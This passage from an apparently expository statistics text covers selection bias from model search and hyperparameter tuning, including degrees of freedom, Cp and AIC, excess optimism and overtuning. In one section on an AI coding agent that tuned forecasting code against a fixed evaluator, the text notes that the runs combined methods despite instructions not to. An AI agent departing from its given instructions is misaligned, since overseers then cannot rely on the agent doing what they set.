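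In the second simulation, a program searched much more extensively, adjusting the weights of 64 frequency bands in the recordings. In each round it scored ten sets of weights by repeatedly splitting the data into training and validation parts, kept the best set, and made ten random variations of it for the next round. After 400 rounds it had scored about 4,000 sets. Hosseini and colleagues ran this search 16 times on shuffled data. All 16 final results were statistically significant on the data used for the search, but only one was significant on the test sets, about what chance would produce at the 5% level.

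The significance test did not account for the search. To see what chance alone would give, the researchers shuffled the labels another 1,000 times and retrained the classifier each time, but they kept the winning weights. They therefore compared the best of about 4,000 attempts with single attempts. Boulesteix and Strobl avoided this by rerunning all 124 variants on every shuffled data set.

Readers can hardly tell from a finished paper that its analysis was tuned. Hosseini and colleagues point out that authors usually leave this tuning out of their methods sections. In an informal survey of brain-classification papers, Hosseini's group rarely found any documented precaution against it.

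### When forty attempts amount to five

A complete count can also mislead, because it gives a tiny adjustment the same weight as a new method. In the first simulation, which compared 40 configurations, the winners' scores on the test sets had a variance of about 0.0002, or a standard deviation of 0.014. If the 40 scores had been independent, with that much noise in each, the best would have averaged about 0.03 above chance. The actual excess was 0.016, which is what the best of about five independent scores would give. The published variance is rounded, so the number could be anywhere from four to seven. The scores were correlated because the configurations used the same 12 people and many differed only in the strength of one penalty.

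The more strongly attempts are correlated, the fewer independent attempts they are equivalent to, so 40 attempts will not always count as five. An analyst can measure the correlation by saving each configuration's prediction for every validation case and checking how often two configurations are wrong on the same cases. Without saved predictions, she can at least group the attempts by method and report both the number of groups and the total. For a rough estimate of the bias, the number of groups is a sensible lower figure for the number of independent attempts, and the total is a cautious upper one.

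### Keeping a complete log

People tend to forget what they tried, particularly the failures, so it helps to write down each attempt when it happens, before deciding whether to keep it. A log for the five Auto polynomials might look like this. The errors are the leave-one-out scores given earlier, but the reasons and the last row are invented.

| Attempt | Change | Reason | Error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
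| 1 | Straight line | Starting point | 24.23 | Keep |
| 2 | Degree two | The line's errors form a curve | 19.25 | Keep |
| 3 | Degree three | Next degree up | 19.33 | Drop |
| 4 | Degree four | Next degree up | 19.42 | Drop |
| 5 | Degree five | Next degree up | 19.03 | Keep |
| 6 | Logged horsepower | The plot looked no straighter | Not scored | Drop |

The sixth row matters because the analyst rejected that version after glancing at a plot. The reasons column records which choices depended on earlier results. A real log should also include the random seed, the data split, the metric and the location of the stored predictions. If nobody kept a log, the analyst can roughly count the attempts from old notebooks and saved versions of the code. A rough count is still useful because the bias grows slowly with the number of attempts.

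Logging is easier when a program makes the attempts. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, tested this with an AI coding agent, a language model that writes and runs its own code. The task was to predict economic growth in the euro area by combining forecasts from 23 professional forecasters. The simple average of such forecasts is known to be hard to beat. A method called peLASSO drops some forecasters and makes the weights of the rest more equal, but it has two tuning parameters, and nobody had a good rule for setting them without using future data. Shin asked the agent to find one.

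The set-up had four files. The first held written instructions. The second held the forecasting code and was the only file the agent was allowed to edit. The third held the evaluator, a fixed program that ran the code on 65 quarters from 2000 to 2016, gave it only past data at each date, and returned its typical error. The fourth was the log. For each attempt, the agent changed the code, ran the evaluator, and added a row to the log with the score and a short description. After logging the attempt, it kept the change if the error had fallen and undid it otherwise.

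Shin ran three searches, each limited to about 200 attempts. He assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended, so the agent could not have used them to score its attempts. The table gives the results from the August 2026 version of the paper. Each error is divided by the error of the simple average, so a figure below 1 means a smaller error than the simple average.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
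|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts logged | 232 | 228 | 201 |
| Kept | 42 | 61 | 46 |
| Discarded | 188 | 164 | 152 |
| Crashed | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Relative error during the search | 0.858 | 0.510 | 0.808 |
| Relative error, 2017–2025 | 0.945 | 0.811 | 1.089 |
| Relative error, 2017–2025 without 2020 | 0.861 | 0.739 | 1.165 |

All three final methods beat the simple average during the search. Two still beat it on the later data, but by smaller margins, and the third did worse than the average. Someone who saw only the search scores would have ranked Run 3 above Run 1.

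Selection is probably not the only reason the margins shrank. The later period included the pandemic, and the simple average's error was about twice as large as before. Without the four quarters of 2020, Run 1 kept nearly all of its advantage. The later period also has only 36 quarters, too few to establish that any of the three methods truly differs from the simple average. When Shin rebuilt the whole data set from current sources, Run 3's relative error for 2017–2025 was 0.962 instead of 1.089. It is safer to conclude that Run 3's advantage did not hold up than that the method is worse than averaging.

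The log can also be used to trace where an apparent gain came from. Run 3 began with the simple average, at an error of 1.504. A refined version of peLASSO had lowered the error to 1.384 by attempt 45, and blending in a second method had lowered it to 1.253 by attempt 138. The search ended at 1.216. Shin later scored two versions from before the blend on the later data. Their relative errors were 1.005 and 1.020, better than the final version's 1.089, although they had scored worse during the search. This looks like overtuning, but 36 quarters are too few to be sure. In Run 2, by contrast, a correction for the forecasters' most recent error accounted for most of the gain both during the search and afterwards.

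The total of 661 attempts includes both near-copies and real departures, which can be distinguished only by their descriptions in the log. Run 1's final method weights each forecaster by past accuracy raised to the power 14, which the agent chose after trying powers between 2 and 20. If one forecaster's typical error is 10% larger than another's and they are otherwise equal, the better one gets 79% of their combined weight with a power of 14 and 78% with a power of 13. Two such attempts are practically the same. But the runs also moved between quite different methods, even though the agent had instructions not to combine peLASSO with others. (It also had instructions to try "more radical approaches" if it ran out of ideas.)

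Even this log is incomplete, because it starts with the agent's first attempt. Diebold and Shin had already used the same quarters in 2019 to develop peLASSO and compare it with other methods, so the data had influenced the starting point before the log began. The language model may also have learned about the years after 2016 from its training text, in which case the later data would not be entirely new. If Shin had seen Run 3 fail, changed the instructions and searched again, the 36 quarters would have become part of the search, and the log would have needed a row for that decision too.

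## Why AIC, Cp and similar criteria miss the search

AIC and Mallows's Cp adjust a model's training error for the number of coefficients but, like the F-test in Freedman's experiment, not for the search that found the model. In some cases, one can calculate how much larger the adjustment should be after a search, but this requires a definition of degrees of freedom that doesn't rely on counting coefficients.

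### Degrees of freedom without counting coefficients

Suppose there are n cases, and each observed outcome yᵢ is a true mean μᵢ plus random noise with variance σ². The noise in one case is uncorrelated with the noise in the others. A fitting method turns the outcomes into fitted values ŷᵢ. If the method follows the noise, a case with an unusually high outcome will tend to get a high fitted value too. The degrees of freedom measure how strongly this happens:

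df = [Cov(ŷ₁, y₁) + Cov(ŷ₂, y₂) + … + Cov(ŷₙ, yₙ)] / σ²

The covariances are taken over many hypothetical repetitions in which the features stay the same, the noise is new each time, and the analyst reruns the whole method. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (Tibshirani, 2014) describes the result as the effective number of parameters the method uses.

The simplest method predicts the average outcome for every case. *Degrees of Freedom* (Wang, Zhao and Fan, 2023) shows that this method has one degree of freedom. Each outcome contributes 1/n of the average, so its covariance with its fitted value is σ²/n, and the n covariances add up to σ². At the other extreme, Cook's degree-99 polynomial passes through all 100 points, so each fitted value equals its outcome and the method has 100 degrees of freedom.

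Least-squares regression on p columns chosen in advance has p degrees of freedom, the same as its number of coefficients. The definition also covers methods for which counting coefficients is impossible or gives the wrong answer. Averaging the outcomes of the k nearest cases involves no coefficients, yet it has n/k degrees of freedom. Ridge regression fits p coefficients but has fewer than p degrees of freedom, because it shrinks them towards zero.

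### Why optimism equals 2σ² times the degrees of freedom

Imagine a second set of outcomes y′ᵢ for the same cases, with the same features and new noise. For each case, the squared error on the new outcome exceeds the squared error on the old one by

(y′ᵢ − ŷᵢ)² − (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = y′ᵢ² − yᵢ² − 2ŷᵢ(y′ᵢ − yᵢ)

The old and new outcomes have the same distribution, so y′ᵢ² and yᵢ² cancel on average. The new outcome is independent of the fitted value, so the average of ŷᵢy′ᵢ is E(ŷᵢ)μᵢ. The old outcome helped to determine the fitted value, so the average of ŷᵢyᵢ is larger, at E(ŷᵢ)μᵢ + Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ). The average difference for one case is therefore 2Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ). Adding up the cases gives

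expected prediction error − expected training error = 2σ² × df

Both errors are totals over the n cases, and the left side is the optimism of the training error. The identity holds for any fitting method, including one that searches through thousands of models, provided the loss is squared error and the noise has constant variance and is uncorrelated between cases. The identity applies to new outcomes for cases with the same features. The error on cars with new horsepower values would usually be slightly larger.

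### What the criteria use instead

The identity suggests a way to estimate prediction error without held-out data, which is to add 2σ² × df to the training error. Mallows's Cp does this with the number of coefficients p as the degrees of freedom:

Cp = training error + 2σ²p

In the Auto data the noise variance is about 19, judging by the leave-one-out errors of the curved fits. For each coefficient, Cp therefore adds about 2 × 19 / 392, or 0.1, to the average squared error. (Some textbooks rescale Cp.)

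AIC applies the same idea to models that assign probabilities to outcomes. If k is the number of fitted parameters, then

AIC = −2 × (log-likelihood) + 2k

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the fitted model gives to the observed data. For regression with normal noise of known variance, AIC and Cp rank models identically. Wang and colleagues write AIC, BIC and a shortcut called generalized cross-validation as formulas that include the degrees of freedom. An analyst who knew the degrees of freedom of her whole search could use that number in the formula, but standard software uses the number of coefficients.

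That number is correct for a regression planned in advance because each fitted value is a fixed weighted sum of the outcomes. If case i's outcome has weight hᵢ in its own fitted value, the covariance between the two is hᵢσ², and in least squares these weights add up to p. After a search, the weights themselves depend on the outcomes, because different outcomes could have led to different columns. The fitted values can then follow the noise through both the coefficients and the choice of columns, but p accounts only for the coefficients.

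Newer criteria have the same limitation. WAIC, the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion, is for Bayesian models, which give a range of plausible parameter values instead of a single best value. Its correction adds up how much the log probability of each observed outcome varies over those plausible values. Gelman and colleagues compare the criteria on a straight line that predicts vote share from economic performance in 15 US presidential elections. The model's three parameters are an intercept, a slope and a noise level. AIC corrects for 3 parameters, WAIC for 2.7, and leave-one-out cross-validation implies a correction of 2.9.

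If a researcher had tried 20 measures of the economy and kept the one that predicted best, all three corrections would still be about 3. Gelman and colleagues warn that selecting a model makes all of these estimates biased, and that selecting from very many candidates can also strongly overfit the data. This is one reason they prefer to use such criteria to understand fitted models rather than to choose among them.

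### The best of 50 useless predictors

A small example shows the size of the missing correction. Suppose there are 100 cases and 50 predictors, none of which is truly related to the outcome. The noise variance is 1, and the true mean is known to be zero, so the model needs no intercept. The predictors are orthogonal, so each one's contribution to the fit doesn't depend on the others. The analyst picks the predictor that fits best and estimates its coefficient by least squares.

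When the outcome is pure noise, the degrees of freedom of a least-squares fit equal its average reduction in total squared error, divided by σ². In units of σ², a predictor chosen in advance reduces the error by the square of one standard normal draw, which averages 1. The best of 50 predictors reduces it by the largest of 50 such squares, which averages about 6.5. The chosen model therefore has one coefficient but uses about 6.5 degrees of freedom, of which about 5.5 are search degrees of freedom. Ye derived this rule in 1998, and Tibshirani describes its general form, in which the degrees of freedom of the best k predictors equal the expected sum of the k largest squares.

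| Average over many data sets | No predictor | One chosen in advance | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 100 | 99 | 93.5 |
| Coefficients | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cp | 100 | 101 | 95.5 |
| Degrees of freedom | 0 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Prediction error | 100 | 101 | 106.5 |

For the first two models, Cp matches the prediction error. For the third it is 11 too low, because it adds 2 to the training error instead of the 13 given by the identity. Cp is also lower with the best predictor than with no predictor whenever the largest square exceeds 2, which happens in all but about one data set in 5,000. The analyst would therefore nearly always keep a useless predictor and report that the prediction error had fallen from 100 to 95.5, when it had risen.

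### Estimating the figure for a real search

There is rarely a formula for the degrees of freedom of a real search, so Ye proposed measuring them by experiment. He defined generalized degrees of freedom as the sum, over all cases, of how much each fitted value would change on average if the true mean of that case rose slightly. With normal noise, this equals the covariance definition.

For a continuous outcome such as fuel economy, the analyst repeatedly adds a small random amount to every outcome, reruns the whole procedure and records the new fitted values. Then, for each case, she fits a straight line that predicts the fitted value from the altered outcome. The slope is near 0 if the fit barely responds to that case and near 1 if it follows the case almost completely. The sum of the n slopes estimates the procedure's generalised degrees of freedom. She can do all this without knowing how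 the procedure works. *Computing AIC for black-box models using Generalised Degrees of Freedom* (2016) uses this method to calculate AIC for algorithms that have no useful parameter count.

Outcomes that are either 0 or 1 need a different method because they can't be changed by a small amount. In *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, Zhou and Landsittel (2026) flip a few outcomes at a time, refitting the model each time, until they have flipped every case once, and then repeat the cycle. In one simulation with 200 cases, they flipped between 1 and 20 outcomes at a time. With ten flips per refit, 100 cycles take 2,000 refits. They found this estimate of effective degrees of freedom more stable than two alternatives based on the likelihood, which agreed with it only when the network described the data well.

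Zhou and Landsittel fixed the size of the network before each set of refits, so each of their figures applies to a single configuration. An analyst who chose the size by trying several would have to repeat the selection in every refit for the estimate to account for the search.

The estimate also depends on the size of the random changes. If they are tiny, nearly every rerun picks the same predictor, and the estimate for that data set includes little more than the effect of fitting the coefficient. Larger changes bring the effect of the search into the estimate but also move the data further from what the analyst observed. Tibshirani and Rosset (2016), in *Excess Optimism*, tried this kind of perturbation on problems with as many unknown means as observations and found that it grossly overestimated the degrees of freedom.

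An analyst who is willing to assume a true mean for every case can use the covariance definition directly. Wang and colleagues simulate many sets of outcomes around the assumed means, run the method on each set, and calculate the covariance between each outcome and its fitted value. Setting all the means to zero shows how much the search overfits pure noise. This amount may differ for data with a real pattern.

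### What best-subset search costs

Best-subset selection considers every possible combination of predictors and picks the one with the lowest training error plus a fixed penalty per predictor. With p orthogonal predictors, scaled so that every estimated coefficient has standard deviation σ, this amounts to keeping each predictor whose estimated coefficient is larger in size than some threshold t. Tibshirani proved that the method then has

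df = E(number kept) + (t/σ) × Σⱼ [φ((t − βⱼ)/σ) + φ((t + βⱼ)/σ)]

Here βⱼ is the true coefficient of predictor j, and φ is the standard normal density. The first term accounts for estimating the coefficients, and the second is the search degrees of freedom. The second term arises because an estimate just below the threshold t is set to zero and one just above it is kept, so a tiny change in the noise can make the fit jump by t. φ measures how often estimates fall close enough to the threshold for this to happen.

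With 100 useless predictors, the search degrees of freedom peak at about 48, when the threshold is one standard deviation. The method then keeps 31.7 predictors on average, so it uses about 80 degrees of freedom in total. The peak occurs at this size even though there are far more subsets of size 50 than of size 32. Tibshirani tentatively suggests that larger subsets give more ways to fit the noise, but would also use more degrees of freedom without any search.

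Choosing the subset that minimizes Cp corresponds to a threshold of √2 (1.41) standard deviations. At that threshold, the formula gives 15.7 predictors kept and 41.5 search degrees of freedom. On average, Cp adds 31σ² to the winning model's training error, when it should add about 114σ².

The number of search degrees of freedom also depends on the true coefficients. Tibshirani calculated it for a case where 10 of the 100 predictors have true coefficients of eight standard deviations and the rest have coefficients of zero. A threshold that keeps about ten predictors selects the same ten almost every time, so the search adds practically no degrees of freedom, just as most of the bias in the best classifier's score disappears when it is clearly ahead of the others. But a stricter threshold that keeps five on average adds over 30 search degrees of freedom, because which of the ten strong predictors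 it keeps depends on the noise.

If all 100 predictors are that strong and the threshold keeps half of them, the formula gives about 370 degrees of freedom, whereas a regression on all 100, with no search, would use only 100. The number is so high because each predictor is close to the threshold, and its estimated coefficient jumps by eight standard deviations when it enters or leaves the model.

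There is no such formula for correlated predictors, so Tibshirani used a simulation with 20 cases and 10 predictors in two correlated groups. He generated the outcomes 100 times from the same true model, ran best-subset selection at several penalties, and estimated the covariances. At one penalty, the chosen model had slightly fewer than 3 coefficients on average but used about 9 degrees of freedom. An adjustment based on the number of coefficients would have been about a third of the correct size.

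Other methods that search also use more degrees of freedom than they have coefficients. Wang and colleagues found this for regression trees, which search for the best places to split the data, and for MARS, which searches for the best places to bend a fitted line. MARS adds a penalty for its search to the criterion it minimizes, but the size of that penalty is assumed before the fit. Wang and colleagues showed that the assumed amount can differ from the degrees of freedom the search actually uses. They adjusted the penalty to match, which improved predictions in their simulations and in two real applications.

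### Why the lasso can count its coefficients

The lasso also uses the outcomes to decide which predictors to keep. It minimizes the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the total size of the coefficients, which sets some of them to exactly zero. Yet with normal noise and a penalty fixed in advance, its degrees of freedom equal the expected number of predictors it keeps. (With highly redundant predictors, this statement needs a technical adjustment.)

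With orthogonal predictors, the lasso drops estimates smaller than the threshold, as best-subset selection does, but it also moves every other estimate towards zero by the threshold. If the threshold is 1 and an estimate falls from 1.1 to 0.9, best-subset selection changes the coefficient from 1.1 to 0, while the lasso changes it from 0.1 to 0. The lasso coefficient changes continuously as an estimate crosses the threshold, so there is no jump to add to the degrees of freedom.

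Tibshirani describes this as a surplus from choosing the predictors, exactly offset by a deficit from shrinking their coefficients. With 100 useless predictors and a threshold of one standard deviation, the lasso keeps 31.7 predictors on average and uses 31.7 degrees of freedom. Refitting the chosen predictors by ordinary least squares removes the shrinkage and raises the degrees of freedom to 80, so the number of coefficients is no longer an adequate correction. People often refit this way to get larger coefficients that are easier to interpret.

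With correlated predictors, refitting after the lasso usually used fewer degrees of freedom than best-subset selection in Tibshirani's simulations. The result also requires a fixed penalty, whereas analysts normally try many and keep the best. That choice is another search, and the number of predictors in the final lasso fit does not account for it.

### The cost of minimizing the criterion

Tibshirani and Rosset study this remaining cost. They start with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, or SURE, which is the training error plus 2σ² times an estimate of the degrees of freedom. For ordinary regression it is the same as Cp. Like a validation error, it is unbiased for a fixed setting, but its minimum is commonly too low. They define excess optimism as

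excess optimism = expected prediction error of the tuned model − expected value of its minimized score

Excess optimism is therefore the selection-induced bias of this kind of score. Dividing it by 2σ² gives the excess degrees of freedom, which are the tuned model's true degrees of freedom minus the average number used in its score.

The excess depends much more on how the candidates differ than on how many there are. In one example, every fitted value is multiplied by the same factor between 0 and 1, chosen to minimize SURE. There are infinitely many possible factors, but the search adds at most 2 excess degrees of freedom because all the candidates are scaled versions of one fit.

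Searching nested models also adds little optimism. In a nested family, each model contains all the predictors of the one before, like polynomials of increasing degree. Tibshirani and Rosset prove that when there is no signal, choosing among them by Cp uses fewer than 10 excess degrees of freedom, however many models there are. For a search of all subsets, by contrast, Breiman estimated in 1992 that with p orthogonal, useless predictors the excess optimism is 0.84pσ², or 0.42 degrees of freedom per predictor. (The exact formula for best-subset search gives 0.83pσ².) With 1,000 predictors, that comes to more than 400 excess degrees of freedom, compared with fewer than 10 for a nested sequence of the same predictors.

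The bound of 10 applies only when there is no signal. Tibshirani and Rosset calculate the excess exactly for two nested models that differ by one predictor. It is 0.415 degrees of freedom if the extra predictor is useless, and at most 0.575 whatever its true coefficient. If the noise in the Auto data met their assumptions, choosing between degree four and degree five by Cp would make the winning average squared error at most 0.06 too low, which is small compared with the winning error of about 19.

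The tuned model's expected prediction error exceeds that of the best fixed setting by at most the excess optimism. When the excess optimism is small, the tuned model's score is nearly unbiased and the chosen setting is nearly as good as the best one. The proof requires only that the score be unbiased for each fixed setting, so the bound also applies to scores on held-out data, and approximately to cross-validation.

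When no formula is available, Tibshirani and Rosset estimate the excess with a bootstrap. The analyst tunes the model, then creates perhaps 1,000 artificial sets of outcomes by adding normal noise with variance σ² to the tuned model's fitted values. She repeats the tuning on every set. The covariances between the artificial outcomes and their fitted values give the degrees of freedom of the whole procedure. To get the excess, she subtracts the average number of degrees of freedom used in the criterion. She then corrects the original score by adding 2σ² times the excess.

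They tested the bootstrap on samples of 10 to 5,000 observations and found it accurate when there was no signal. With a real signal and large samples, it tended to underestimate the excess, though the estimate was still reasonable. In some of these cases it greatly underestimated both the total and the counted degrees of freedom, but the errors largely cancelled when one was subtracted from the other. The method needs a value for σ² and, like Faraway's approach, a procedure that a program can repeat.

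In *A comment and erratum on "Excess Optimism"* (2021), Cauchois, Ali and Duchi show that the equation behind the general bounds for subset regression omitted a term. The missing term depends on the true signal and vanishes when there is none, so the bound of 10 for nested models without signal still holds. The corrected result shows that the excess degrees of freedom grow no faster than √(p\* × ln M) if the true model is among the candidates and isn't too small, where p\* is the size of the true model and M is the number of candidates. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 therefore raises the bound by only about 41%. The result includes an unspecified constant, so an analyst can't use it to calculate a correction for her own score.

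The omission matters most when the signal is strong. Tibshirani and Rosset had used the incomplete equation to conclude that best-subset search adds at most 2.29 search degrees of freedom per predictor. But in the example with 100 strong predictors, Tibshirani's earlier formula gives 3.2 per predictor. Cauchois and colleagues confirm a modified form of the main conclusion, that when there are not too many candidates relative to the best model's error, the model chosen by Cp predicts almost as well as the best candidate.

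### Criteria that charge for the candidates

Some criteria include the number of available predictors in the penalty. In 1994, Foster and George introduced the risk inflation criterion (RIC), which replaces Cp's penalty of 2σ² per coefficient with 2σ² ln p, where p is the number of available predictors, including those the final model leaves out. They chose this penalty to limit the worst-case error relative to that of someone who knew in advance which predictors to include. The factor 2 ln p roughly approximates the largest of p squared noise draws. For 50 predictors, it is 7.8, while the largest squared draw averages 6.5.

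The extended BIC, which Chen and Chen proposed in 2008, starts from the ordinary BIC. BIC adds ln n for each coefficient, where n is the number of cases. The extended version also adds

2γ × ln(number of possible models with k predictors)

Here k is the number of predictors in the model and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. The penalty reflects how many models of each size the analyst could have picked. With 50 candidate predictors, there are 50 possible models with one predictor and 1,225 with two. Setting γ = 1 gives every model size the same prior probability, however many models of that size exist.

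The table applies these penalties to the example with 100 cases and 50 useless predictors. The last column shows how often each criterion would favour the best predictor over no predictor.

| Criterion | Penalty for one predictor, in units of σ² | Chance of favouring a useless predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Cp or AIC | 2 | Over 99.9% |
| BIC | 4.6 | 80% |
| RIC | 7.8 | 23% |
| Extended BIC, γ = 1 | 12.4 | 2% |

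The stricter criteria choose much better here, but they don't necessarily give an unbiased estimate of prediction error. The best predictor has an average training error of 93.5, so its RIC score averages 101.3, while its prediction error is 106.5. The extended BIC averages 105.9, but it is close only by coincidence, because its penalty would rise with the number of cases even though the search degrees of freedom in this example would stay the same. Gelman and colleagues point out that BIC was never meant to estimate predictive performance.

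To use either criterion, the analyst must be able to list the candidate predictors, including any transformed versions she tried. Like Harrell's rule, neither criterion accounts for choices such as an outlier rule or a change of algorithm. Neither penalty depends on the correlation between predictors, so 50 nearly identical predictors raise it as much as 50 unrelated ones.

Stricter penalties also remove weak predictors that are worth keeping. Suppose one of the 50 has a true coefficient of two standard deviations. Leaving it out adds 4σ² to the total prediction error, while estimating its coefficient adds only σ². Cp would keep this predictor 72% of the time, RIC 21% and the extended BIC about 6%. The best criterion for prediction therefore depends on how many candidates have weak but real effects, which the analyst usually doesn't know.

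## Deciding how long to tune and which configuration to keep

If a criterion overestimates every configuration's error by five points, the ranking is still right, so the analyst still picks the best configuration. Random noise does more harm because it can change the ranking. The analyst may then choose a worse model and also overestimate its accuracy.

### Why noise matters as much as bias

Suppose two configurations have true error rates of 20% and 21%. A biased criterion overestimates both by about 5 points, with noise of 0.1 points (one standard deviation). An unbiased criterion is right on average, but each estimate has independent noise of 2 points. The biased criterion almost always picks the better configuration, while the unbiased one picks the worse configuration 36% of the time.

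Researchers often recommended leave-one-out cross-validation for tuning because it is almost unbiased. In 2010, Cawley and Talbot argued that a criterion's variance is at least as important as its bias, and demonstrated the effect of variance in an experiment with artificial data.

They generated 1,000 data sets of 64 cases, each with two features and two classes. The classifier's three tuning parameters were the strength of a penalty and a scale for each feature. For each data set, an optimizer adjusted these step by step to reduce the four-fold cross-validation error. Averaged over the 1,000 data sets, the cross-validation error kept falling throughout the search. The true error also fell at first, but after about 30 to 40 steps it began to rise slowly because the optimizer was by then mostly fitting peculiarities of the 64 cases.

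They found the same problem in 13 benchmark data sets, where they compared a simple version of the classifier, with one scale for all features, and a flexible version, with a separate scale for each. The two versions are identical when all the scales are equal, so with perfect tuning the flexible version would be at least as good. On eight of the 13 data sets, however, the flexible version had a better leave-one-out score but a worse test error. The difference was largest on the heart data set, which has 13 features and 170 training cases. There, the flexible version got 22.8% of test cases wrong and the simple one 16.7%. The flexible version was significantly better on only one data set, which had 1,300 training cases. With few cases, an analyst may therefore do better by tuning fewer parameters.

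### Measuring overtuning

Schneider and colleagues measure overtuning as the incumbent's true error minus the lowest true error of any incumbent so far. Here is an example of a four-step search, with invented numbers.

| Step | Validation error of new configuration | True error of new configuration | Incumbent after this step | Overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 32% | Configuration 1 | 0 |
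| 2 | 26% | 27% | Configuration 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 27% | 25% | Configuration 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 24% | 29% | Configuration 4 | 2 points |

At step 4 the search switches from a configuration with a true error of 27% to one with 29%, so the overtuning is 2 points. Configuration 3 has the lowest true error of the four, but it doesn't count toward overtuning because its validation error is higher than configuration 2's, so it never becomes the incumbent. Schneider and colleagues use a separate measure, test regret, for the gap between the final configuration and the best one tried, which is 4 points here.

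Two points of overtuning may be a lot or a little, depending on how much the search could gain. Relative overtuning takes this into account:

relative overtuning = overtuning / (true error of the first configuration − lowest true error of any incumbent)

In the example this is 2 / (32 − 27), or 0.4, so the search lost 40% of the improvement it had made. If configuration 4 had a true error of 32%, relative overtuning would be 1 and the search would have gained nothing. At 33% it would be 1.2, and the analyst would have done better to keep her first attempt.

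An analyst who tries only one configuration cannot overtune, but her model may still be poor. Schneider and colleagues give an example in which a single untuned configuration has a true error of 35%, while a search over ten ends at 22% despite 2 points of overtuning. A remedy that reduces overtuning is therefore useful only if it also improves the final model.

### How often tuning makes the choice worse

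Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs to find out how common overtuning is. The runs covered many algorithms, including neural networks, boosted trees and linear models, on classification and regression tasks. All the runs used random search or a fixed grid, and the original researchers had recorded both a validation score and a test score.

Relative overtuning is unstable when the possible gain is close to zero. Schneider and colleagues therefore left out runs in which no incumbent improved on the first configuration's test score by at least 0.001, which is a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. This removed about 38.5% of the runs. Of the remaining runs:

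- about 60% had no overtuning;
- about 10% lost less than a tenth of their gain;
- about 20% lost more than that but kept some of it;
- about 10% ended no better than the starting configuration.

The last figure excludes runs that had almost nothing to gain, so it is not the chance that tuning fails to help. If we include those runs, about 45% of all runs ended with a model that was not noticeably better than the first one. In most of these, no incumbent was noticeably better than the first model at any point in the search.

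Overtuning also varied a lot between collections. One, with neural networks on four regression data sets, had almost none. In two others, more than half of the runs had some, and more than 15% ended worse than they began. Some of the smallest amounts are probably not real, because test scores are noisy too. An earlier incumbent can score better than the final one by luck, and the measure counts that as overtuning.

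### What makes overtuning more likely

One of the seven collections comes from *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler, Schneider and colleagues, 2024). The collection covers every combination of four algorithms, three metrics, three sample sizes and four ways of splitting the data, on ten two-class data sets. Schneider and colleagues could therefore estimate the effect of each choice from 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each.

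The table converts their estimates into multipliers. The odds are the chance of overtuning divided by the chance of none, and "× 0.5" means they are halved. The last column shows how the size of relative overtuning changes in searches where overtuning occurs.

| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Size of relative overtuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases instead of 500 | × 0.76 | × 0.88 |
| 5,000 cases instead of 500 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
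| Five-fold cross-validation instead of one 80/20 split | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| Five-fold cross-validation repeated five times instead of one 80/20 split | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| AUC instead of accuracy | × 2.1 | × 0.80 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | × 1.2 | × 0.46 |
| Neural network instead of linear model | × 3.3 | × 3.4 |
| XGBoost instead of linear model | × 3.8 | × 8.8 |
| CatBoost instead of linear model | × 5.0 | × 15 |

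More data and more thorough cross-validation both reduce overtuning because they make the scores less noisy. They also lowered test regret, which means the final choices were better. The choice of algorithm matters even more. XGBoost and CatBoost, which build many small decision trees one after another, overtuned far more than the linear model, especially with a single split. Most of this disappeared with repeated cross-validation.

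Searches that used accuracy overtuned less often than those that used log loss (a penalty for giving the true class a low probability), but more severely when they did. They may have overtuned less often because accuracy changes in steps. With 100 validation cases, a new configuration must get at least one more case right to become the incumbent, so the incumbent changes less often.

In the fitted model, the odds of overtuning roughly doubled over the first half of the search and then levelled off. This result does not support a fixed limit on the number of configurations.

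These were random searches, in which earlier scores don't affect which configurations are tried next. Bayesian optimization uses earlier scores to model how the score depends on the tuning parameters, then uses that model to pick promising settings. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, ran both kinds of search 100 times on each of 64 data sets, with 250 configurations per search. At every step they measured how far the new configuration's validation score exceeded its test score. They averaged over all new configurations, not only the best ones, so selecting the best score could not explain a growing gap. With Bayesian optimization, they found evidence that the gap grew on 41 of the 48 classification data sets, because the search was moving towards settings that happened to suit the validation cases.

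This inflates the winning score further, but it doesn't necessarily make the winning configuration worse. Schneider and colleagues compared two Bayesian optimization programs with random search. Both programs overtuned slightly more often than random search but lost less performance when they did. One also had slightly lower test regret than random search, and the other had about the same.

### Scoring each configuration more thoroughly

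Repeated cross-validation has the most consistent evidence behind it, but it requires many model fits. Five-fold cross-validation repeated five times needs 25 fits per configuration, compared with one for a single split. One way to save time is to drop a configuration if it scores poorly on the first few folds and run all 25 fits only for the promising ones.

Cross-validation also doesn't make the winning score safe to report. On the adult data set, which has 48,842 cases, Schröder and colleagues found that the measured accuracy of the configuration chosen by Bayesian optimization was 2.2 points too high with a single validation set of 500 cases and still 1.3 points too high with ten-fold cross-validation. An accurate estimate requires fresh data or another method, such as nested cross-validation.

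Reshuffling is a cheaper remedy. Analysts usually score every configuration on the same split, so that none gets easier validation cases than another. With reshuffling, each new configuration gets its own random split. (This is different from reshuffling one configuration's folds until its score improves.)

Reshuffling can help even though it makes comparisons between configurations noisier. Errors that all configurations share don't affect which one wins, and reshuffling turns some of them into separate errors. Nagler and colleagues calculated that, for large samples, reshuffling a single split leaves the variance of each score unchanged but multiplies the covariance between two configurations' scores by α, the share of cases in the validation set. With an 80/20 split, the covariance falls to a fifth. In k-fold cross-validation, reshuffling has almost no effect, because each case serves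 for validation exactly once, whichever fold it falls into.

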